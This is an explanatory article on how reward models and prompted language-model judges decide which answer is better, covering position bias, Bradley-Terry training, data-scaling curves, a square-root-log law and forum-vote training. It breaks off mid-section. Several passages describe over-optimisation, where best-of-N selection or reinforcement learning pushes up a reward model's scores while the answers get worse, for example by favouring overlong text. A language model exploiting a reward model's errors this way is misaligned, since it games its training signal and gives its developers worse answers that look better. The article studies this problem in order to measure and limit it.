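# Training reward models on more preference data to judge more accurately than prompted language models

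## How reward models and prompted judges reach a verdict

Companies that build large language models (programs that generate text one fragment, or token, at a time) constantly need to know which of two answers to the same question is better. They need these judgments to compare models, to filter training text and, most of all, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Human judges are slow and expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) estimates that 19,500 comparisons of long answers would cost about $82,000 in human labour. At the paper's assumed reading speed, they would take roughly 100 days of reading without a break. A cheap commercial model makes the same number of comparisons for under $7.

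The two main kinds of automated judge are prompted judges and reward models. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the answers and an instruction to compare them, with no training for that task. A reward model is trained to judge, using records of what people chose. The basic record is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer someone preferred. Training takes money and data, so it is worthwhile only if the reward model judges more accurately than a prompted judge, and adding data is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy further.

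### The prompted judge

A prompted judge receives one block of text. The template in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) begins with an instruction to act as an impartial judge, choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It then gives the user's question and the two answers, labelled A and B. The model writes a short comparison and ends with a letter, A or B for the winner or C for a tie, which ordinary software extracts.

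Other templates have the model mark a single answer from 1 to 10, or give it a reference solution to compare against. Marks are convenient but coarse. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that general models tend to give several of four candidates the same mark. The wording of a template affects accuracy enough that the template counts as part of the judge. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 51% to 57% when they replaced a bare request for a verdict with a template that had the model write its own answer first.

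The order of the two answers affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It picked answer A as more detailed and wider in range when A came first, then picked B for much the same reasons when B came first. This tendency is called position bias, and the prompt template included an explicit instruction to avoid it. On pairs of near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in the two orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 24% of the time.

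Those judges are outdated, but newer ones have the same problem to a lesser degree. Feng and colleagues tested thirteen models as judges. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When one model had written all the answers, so they differed only slightly, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. Graduate students judging a sample of the same material were inconsistent on 15% and 33% of pairs, but different students judged the two orders, so their rates include disagreement between people.

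Language models usually sample their output, so randomness could explain some of their inconsistency as judges, but at least in small models, order alone can also change the verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 pairs with the randomness removed. Repeating a pair in the same order never changed the verdict, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

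A single order cannot expose the problem, for a reason that Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, set out algebraically. Let θ stand for how strongly the judge favours answer A on its content, and β for the pull of the first position. The log-odds of a verdict for A are then

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

One order yields only the sum of the two terms. Both orders together yield each term separately. If the log-odds are 1.0 with A first and −0.6 with A second, then θ is 0.1 and β is 0.4: the judge slightly favours A, and position counts four times as much as content. (The algebra assumes that position pulls equally hard on every pair, which is surely a simplification.)

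A fixed correction would not work either, because the direction of the bias varies between judges. The 2023 judges mostly favoured the first answer. In a test on summaries of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found 908 pairs on which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. It chose the second-placed answer both times in 794 of these pairs, and the first-placed answer both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position.

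Evaluators therefore usually judge every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and call everything else a tie. The second judgment doubles the computation, but it also helps identify unreliable verdicts. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60–69% of the time. When the verdict flipped, the first verdict was right 47–51% of the time, close to chance.

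### The scalar reward model

Developers build a scalar reward model from a language model too. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with a single linear layer, called the score head (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WorldPM*). The score head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce one number.

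A reward model takes the prompt and one answer together and scores the answer in a single pass through the network, without generating any text. The score is the output at the answer's last token, usually an end-of-text marker. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains. Using the last token makes sense because, in this kind of network, each token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the final one covers the whole answer.

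Training gives the scores their meaning, by way of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that people prefer the first at

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The loss on a preference pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner:

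loss = −ln P(labelled winner preferred).

If the model scores the preferred answer in a pair at 1.2 and the other at 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label were reversed and the scores stayed the same, the labelled winner would have a probability of only 31%, and the loss would be 1.17. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 under either label.

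The loss also scales each pair's effect on the model's weights by one minus the probability the model gives to the labelled winner. This factor is 0.31 in the example, and would be 0.69 if the label were reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicitly concentrating on hard examples, since pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly have little effect. But it also means that wrong labels have the most effect where the model's ranking was confident and correct. With a score gap of 3, the factor is about 0.05 for a correct label and 0.95 for a wrong one, roughly twenty times as large.

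The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) accounts for this when reporting its results. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and nothing in the training makes scores comparable across prompts.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids position bias because the answers have no order. The scores also always give a consistent ranking, whereas a prompted judge can prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. Scoring takes less computation, too. Six answers need six passes, while a prompted judge that compares every pair in both orders needs thirty calls. However, a scalar reward model's criteria are harder to change. They come from its training pairs, so changing them generally means finding new pairs, whereas anyone can change a prompted judge's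 criteria by rewriting a sentence of its instructions. Reward models also have their own biases. Malik and colleagues found that they lean slightly towards text from the language model they were built on.

A generative reward model is a language model trained to write a comparison or critique before giving its verdict. It works much like a prompted judge that has had extra training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers the two under one heading.

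### Judging accuracy and best-of-N

Judging accuracy is the share of test items on which the judge picks the answer labelled as better. It ignores the margin between scores, so a judge that gives the better answer 1.2 and the other 0.4 gets the same credit as one that gives them 5 and 0.4. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% when one of four answers is correct, so an accuracy of 75% is halfway from chance to a perfect score on pairs and two-thirds of the way on four-way items.

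How a test treats verdicts that flip when the responses are swapped can also shift comparisons between trained and prompted judges by several points. Tan and colleagues run each prompted judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, shuffle the positions and call the judge once. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and inconsistent on the rest. It would score 60% under the first method and an average of 70% under the second. Under the first method, a judge that guessed at random on each call would average 25%, because it would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time, while a reward model with random scores would still average 50%.

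A judge can be used for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. A judge's accuracy on tests seems to predict fairly well how good its choices will be. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and the quality of the choices correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on their benchmark. The relationship was weaker in reinforcement learning, where reward models with quite different scores produced similarly good language models. Frick and colleagues point out that a larger N makes the pool of answers more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a bad one that scores well.

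### What the benchmarks measure

Six general benchmarks account for most published comparisons between judges. What separates them is where the labels come from.

Some labels record preference. The human half of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), built by Frick and colleagues, contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The accuracy figure excludes tied votes. RMB, also from 2024, covers helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied most of its labels and people checked them, so a high score partly measures agreement with GPT-4, an older model. A judge should not be expected to reach 100% on preference labels, because people disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that humans agreed a little over 80% of the time.

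Other labels record correctness:

- PPE's second half takes 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, with 32 answers to each. Programs check which answers are right.
- RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts with one good and one bad answer each, covering chat, safety and reasoning. It is a mixed case, because some of its chat pairs started out as preference data that its makers then checked by hand.
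- RewardBench 2 (2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, mostly with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Most of the prompts are new, so judges are less likely to have met them in training.
- RM-Bench (2024) covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the chat items, its makers inserted factual errors into answers.
- JudgeBench (2024) has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one subtly wrong, which makes the test unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

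Some of the labels in RewardBench 2 measure correctness only loosely. The safety labels depend on a rubric about when a model should refuse. The factuality labels come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to agree on each item, so general models helped label a benchmark now used to evaluate other general models.

Training on preference data may add less where the label records correctness, because a strong general model can often work out the answer itself. Tan and colleagues had the same models solve problems and judge answers to them, and the two abilities were closely related. GPT-4o scored 55% at solving and 57% at judging, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% and 64%. On such tests, a prompted judge should improve as general models do, even without more preference data.

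Taste is harder to work out by reasoning. *DSArena* (2026) compared human choices between data-analysis reports with those of three prompted judges. The people more often chose visually richer reports, while the judges gave more credit for heavy tool use and formal validation. A reward model trained on the human votes might learn these human preferences, but the gain may not be large. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a trained reward model matched people's choices between websites 70.8% of the time, against 69.1% for a prompted Gemini 3 Flash. General models have usually been trained with RLHF and have already learned a good deal about what people like, which may leave less for additional preference data to teach them.

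## How much each doubling of preference data adds

More preference pairs make a reward model more accurate, but the gain per pair shrinks quickly. In the early measurements, accuracy rose by about one percentage point each time the amount of data doubled. At that rate, going from 10,000 pairs to 20,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, for a tenth of the labelling cost.

### The learning curves of 2020 and 2022

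In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. Accuracy showed no sign of a plateau by 64,000 comparisons, which was all the data they had. But if the 1.1% is in percentage points, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 added only 3.3 points. At that rate, another 3.3 would have required more than half a million comparisons, and the first 64,000 had already taken thousands of hours to label.

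Two years later, Anthropic published a formula. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had paid workers chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. This gave them about 96,000 preference pairs, on which they trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For a model with P parameters and D pairs, they found that

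accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000).

With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 pairs, both logarithms are zero and the accuracy is 72%. Bai and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, doubling D adds 0.015 × ln 2, or about one percentage point, which is close to the figure from 2020. Base 10 would give less than half a point, so the natural logarithm seems more likely.

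On that reading, raising accuracy from 72% to 80% with data alone requires 0.015 ln(D / 80,000) = 0.08, so D is about 207 times 80,000, or 16.6 million pairs. This is more than 170 times the whole dataset and far outside the range of the fit, and the line may well bend long before then. Reaching 80% with model size alone would take about 90,000 times as many parameters.

Stiennon and colleagues gained more accuracy from doubling the model's size than from doubling the data, but in Anthropic's formula doubling the data adds about twice as much as doubling the model's size. D leaves out some of Anthropic's preference data, because the reward models first trained on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and only then on the workers' choices.

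The formula also failed when Bai and colleagues trained on a second dataset, the summary comparisons from 2020. The curves changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula described them. They suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that generated the data. Even mixing their own helpfulness data with data about harmful replies made the trends less regular. One point per doubling therefore describes particular datasets and can't be used as a general rule.

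Accuracy probably rises slowly in part because of the labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the paid workers only about 63% of the time, so many labels must be hard for anyone to predict. Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on summaries of news articles, which they had not trained it on. It matched the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, and the labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time. This suggests the model may have little room left to improve, although agreement between two people is not a strict ceiling, since a model that has learned the typical judgment can predict one person better than another person does.

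Judging answers also gets harder as language models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers had high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them. A reward model's accuracy on answers from older language models may therefore overstate how well it judges answers from newer ones.

### Four datasets compared

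By 2024 there were enough public datasets to check whether the gain per doubling was similar across them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data on helpful and harmful replies. UltraFeedback contains answers that language models wrote and ranked. LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF is about safety. The researchers trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on increasing amounts of each dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

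The gains varied considerably across datasets, with SafeRLHF giving the largest, an average of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. Reaching 95% of the full dataset's accuracy took at least half of SafeRLHF but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. The difference is apparently because SafeRLHF's pairs repeat each other less. Size does not explain it, since LMSYS is about as large as SafeRLHF and saturated sooner.

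The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. A larger model has probably learned more about what people like before it trains on any pairs. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) found that larger reward models generally improved faster with data. Its labels came from another reward model and had no random errors, which may have left the larger models more to learn. All these base models are old (the 7-billion-parameter ones were versions of Llama 2, from 2023), and the effect of model size could be different for current ones.

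Extra data helped much less on RewardBench, whose prompts mostly differ from the training pairs. For most datasets and categories, performance did not improve with dataset size and sometimes got worse. About 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, was often enough. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size tested, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They recommend that anyone releasing a new dataset report how much the full dataset improves performance over a tenth or a quarter of it.

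Reward models can keep improving beyond 100,000 pairs. Shen and colleagues note that Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million examples, and Wang and colleagues have since trained on 15 million pairs taken from forum votes. The quality of the pairs also matters, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used both human and automated checks to clean 40 million pairs. Some newer curves don't include the number of human pairs. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for instance, reports that loss falls smoothly as model size and computing power increase.

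Training on the same pairs again does not substitute for collecting new ones. Gao and colleagues compared four passes over a dataset with one pass over a dataset four times as large. The extra passes did not improve the answers the reward model selected, while the extra data helped substantially. *Command A* (2025) found that a second pass made performance collapse, because reward models easily memorise their training pairs. Its reward model trained once on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 better ones.

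New prompts also seem to help more than new answers to old prompts, although both help. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found this in *Does RLHF Scale?*, where they trained reward models on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code, and measured the quality of the answers the models picked in best-of-N. Two datasets with the same number of pairs can therefore improve a reward model by quite different amounts.

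### Over-optimisation and the divergence budget

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour answers that the reward model scores highly. Beyond some point, either method can keep raising the scores while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained a series of summarisers against one reward model, allowing each to drift further from the original language model than the last, and had people compare their summaries with ones written by Reddit users. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

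Selection can go wrong because a score is partly error, and picking the highest score favours answers with large errors in their favour. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case, in which the error is independent of an answer's true quality and both are normally distributed. The share of the apparent improvement that is real is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

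If answer quality and the reward model's errors have equal variance, half of the improvement in score is real. Quality then rises less than the score does, but it still rises. It can fall only if the errors are worse among unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, and strong selection will then pick overlong answers.

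To limit the damage, developers restrict how far selection or training may move a language model from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) for the probability after selection or training. These probabilities are called the model's policy. The divergence is

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

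summed over all possible answers. It is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A divergence budget, K, is an upper limit on this number, averaged over prompts.

For best-of-N, researchers calculate the divergence as K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing among 16 answers gives a divergence of about 1.8, and choosing among 8,192 gives about 8.0. Once N is large, doubling N adds about 0.7 to K.

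Gao and colleagues used this measure to chart over-optimisation precisely. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for them, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these, used the small models to select answers, and had the gold model score the results. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

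R = d(α − βd), where d = √K,

and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises until d reaches α/2β and falls after that. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before it did harm. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, β log d replaces βd in the formula. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

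Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more data produced better answers and less over-optimisation, but α and β did not change with it in a regular way, so they had no formula for the size of the improvement.

### The square-root-log law

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) examines how much improvement M comparisons can support, however well a reward model is trained on them. It finds that the gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where K is the divergence budget, so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

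The theory assumes a simplified world with a large stock of possible answers, each with a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the scores. The original policy picks among relevant answers without regard to quality, so its average score is μ. The new policy can use all the comparison labels to pick an answer. Its gain, Δ, is the expected true score of that answer minus μ.

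The limit from the budget relies on a standard inequality. For any two probability distributions P and Q and any function f,

E_P[f] ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + ln E_Q[exp(f)],

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. Let P describe the new policy and Q the original one, and let f be t(R − μ), where R is the true score of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The left side is then tΔ, and the divergence is at most K. Under the original policy, R is just a random draw from the normal distribution, for which the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is exp(t²σ²/2). Substituting these and dividing by t gives

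Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. At that value the inequality becomes Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from the data starts with a count. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. The new policy therefore cannot beat a rule that always picks the best relevant answer among those 2M. Let Z be the amount by which that answer's score exceeds μ, or zero if none of them does. Then Δ is at most the average of Z. Whichever answer is best, exp(tZ) cannot exceed 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over all the relevant compared answers. On average there are at most 2pM of these, so

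E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).

The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t E[Z]) is no larger than E[exp(tZ)] (this is Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the argument. Both limits apply at once, so

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

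The result reflects how rare extreme values are in a normal distribution. The best of m random draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of m, and the comparisons give the policy information about at most 2M draws.

The table shows the limit that the data alone places on the gain, assuming the budget is large enough not to matter. The gain is in units of σ and is given for two values of p.

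| Comparisons (M) | Limit on the gain if p = 1 | Limit on the gain if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| 6,000 | 4.33 | 2.26 |
| 60,000 | 4.84 | 3.10 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 3.58 |

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only about 37%. The first doubling, to 1,200, adds 4.8%, and the last, from 150,000, adds 2.7%.

However, p = 1 makes the very generous assumption that every answer is relevant to every prompt, so the 37% figure applies to data that carry over perfectly from one prompt to another. When data carry over badly, the limit is lower throughout but rises by a larger proportion with the same increase in data. For example, if one answer in a thousand is relevant, the limit nearly triples, because 600 comparisons provide almost no information about any particular prompt.

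Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the upper limit if the comparisons are well chosen. They take √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. The gain then grows almost as fast as the upper limit, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). Since the logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, the upper limit exceeds this gain by a factor of at most about √2 when there is a lot of data.

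By the same law, the budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while with a larger one, selection starts to favor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. In best-of-N, doubling the data would justify roughly doubling N.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a setup much like Gao's, using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, had a small language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons for the gold model to label. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each reward model then chose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score that any value of N produced.

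In the tests without random label errors, the square root of log M explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores (measured by R²). M itself and the square root of M fitted far worse. For the smallest reward model, for example, they explained 57% and 80%.

A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of log M. For the smallest model, the logarithm had an R² of 0.990 against 0.992, and the statistical test could not distinguish the two fits, although it favoured the square root for both larger models. The fits are so close because log M only about doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root is nearly linear in log M. Both curves imply steeply diminishing returns, so the choice between them makes little difference to whether to buy more data.

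Random errors in the labels had little effect. Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, and the R² stayed between 0.947 and 0.963. Similarly, Shen and colleagues deliberately reversed 30% of the labels in their four datasets and still got 79% to 95% of the original accuracy.

The fit supports the predicted shape of the curve more than the whole formula. Each fit had two adjustable constants and only ten points. The largest N corresponds to a budget of 8.0, so if p were 1, the budget would become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons and the theoretical ceiling would be flat beyond that. But the measured gains kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either p was well below 1 or the gains were still well under the ceiling. We can't tell which from this experiment. The gold scores were not normally distributed, which suggests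 that the pattern does not depend on the assumption of normality.

Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the dataset grew by adding prompts, from two at 600 comparisons to a thousand at 300,000. Adding prompts was what helped most in the experiments of Hou and colleagues. Three hundred more comparisons on the same prompts might have helped less than 300 on a new one, and the 300,000 comparisons might have helped more if each had used a different prompt.

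The main limitation is that a model supplied the labels. Any errors in the labels were random departures from a single set of true scores. People also disagree because they want different things, and no amount of data will turn those differences into one correct answer. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual language model training to future work.

Results may well differ when a reward model is used to train a language model, because the answers being judged change as the language model learns. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained generative reward models to choose between stories, again with labels from a larger model. Some reasoned before deciding and others gave only a verdict. The ones that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But when the reward models were used to train story-writing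 models, the verdict-only ones produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the larger model. An earlier, less accurate version of a reasoning reward model could also produce a better writer than a later version of the same model. The reasoning and verdict-only models were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain why the verdict-only models produced better writers.

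Accuracy doesn't measure the margin between scores, which also matters in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a language model can still learn very slowly from a scalar reward model that ranks every answer correctly, because nearly identical scores provide almost no signal to learn from. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Hou and colleagues also got much smaller gains from reinforcement learning than from best-of-N with the same reward models.

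## What 15 million forum votes taught reward models

The cost of paying people to label pairs limits how far a learning curve can be extended. Votes on online forums can replace paid labels, because users have been voting on each other's answers for years. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team released WorldPM, a set of reward models trained on about 15 million pairs built from such votes. Training on more pairs made the models better at spotting flawed answers and made the largest one better at recognising correct answers, but it did not make the models match people's choices more often on matters of taste.

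Learning from forums first is an older idea. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary language-model training and training on a small set of human labels. In this stage the model learned from millions of pairs built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the worse text was a version that an editor had reverted as suspected vandalism. With only 500 pairs from the final task, the extra stage clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller.

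The forum stage worked better when the model learned only to tell good text from bad, not to rank it. The advantage was about 5 points of accuracy with 500 pairs in the final stage and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model has to unlearn a forum's detailed ranking when the new task ranks things differently. They did not measure how the amount of forum data affected the results, a question Wang and colleagues studied.

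### From votes to preference pairs

Stack Exchange is a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites. Users can vote an answer up or down, and the person who asked can accept one answer. Wang and colleagues counted an acceptance as one more upvote and subtracted the downvotes. Two answers to the same question form a preference pair if their totals differ. For example, a user asked where a front-end web developer could start freelancing. One answer had 11 votes and another had 8, so the first is labelled as preferred. Most questions have only one answer, and many answers have no votes, so much of the data yields no pairs.

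Discarding pairs with a gap of only one or two votes would bring no clear gain. To test whether such small gaps were informative, the researchers sorted pairs by the size of the gap and trained a model on each group. Every model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes was between 62.3% and 63.1%. The model trained on gaps of one or two votes did worse than the others on RewardBench (80% against 84–86%) but slightly better on RM-Bench.

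To choose a forum, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The table gives each model's judging accuracy in per cent. The last column shows an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model for comparison.

| Benchmark | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM (existing model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
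| PPE, correctness | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange did best of the three on every benchmark. Its mathematics site alone did about as well as the whole network, even on general chat, so what the model learned can't have depended much on the topic. Reddit did poorly, but its votes can still be useful for some purposes. Raychev and colleagues used votes on Reddit stories to train the larger model that labelled their story comparisons.

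Some of Stack Exchange's advantage seems to come from cleaner labels. Wang and colleagues had an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model score the pairs, and discarded those it ranked differently from the voters. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, about level with the Stack Exchange model's. The same filter raised the Stack Exchange model's score by only half a point.

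Wang and colleagues then trained models on the pairs the filter had rejected. These models scored between 16% and 38% on the benchmarks, far below chance, and reversing their choices would have made them nearly as accurate as models trained on the pairs that passed. They concluded that the rejected pairs record real preferences that conflict with those the filter selects for, and they kept such pairs in the main experiment. But the result would look the same if many of those labels were wrong, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding more uncurated pairs does not keep improving a reward model.

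Votes also depend on how a forum displays its answers. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) corrects Stack Exchange votes for distortions caused by an answer's position on the page and by voters' tendency to follow earlier votes. WorldPM's pairs use the raw totals, so both distortions remain in the labels.

### Three different learning curves

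Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, showing each model every pair once. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets, none of which came from the forum. The results fell into three groups.

**Adversarial tests** contain answers that look good but have inserted factual errors, or are polished but incomplete or off topic. On all three tests, loss fell as a power law for models of every size, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by about the same percentage. Wang and colleagues infer that reward models overrate superficially good answers partly because they were trained on too little data.

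**Objective tests** have a correct answer. The six tests covered coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, and only the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction-following, but its loss rose on harder tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. The smallest model improved on none. Wang and colleagues call this an emergent ability, though three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise. A simpler explanation, consistent with Tan and colleagues' results, may be that a judge needs to be able to work out the answer, and votes would not give a small model knowledge it lacks.

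In **subjective tests**, the correct answer is the one somebody preferred. The labels came from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators (in a dataset called HelpSteer2) and GPT-4 (in RMB). On these tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose for models of every size. The smallest model did worst, but the 72-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over the 7-billion-parameter one.

In the largest run, the training loss dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs, while the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) spiked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but a single run isn't enough to confirm this.

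### Length, formatting and style control

Wang and colleagues think scores on the subjective tests stalled because of style. They argue that more training makes a reward model less swayed by length and formatting, but some human and AI labels still favor both, so a model that judges content better can score worse.

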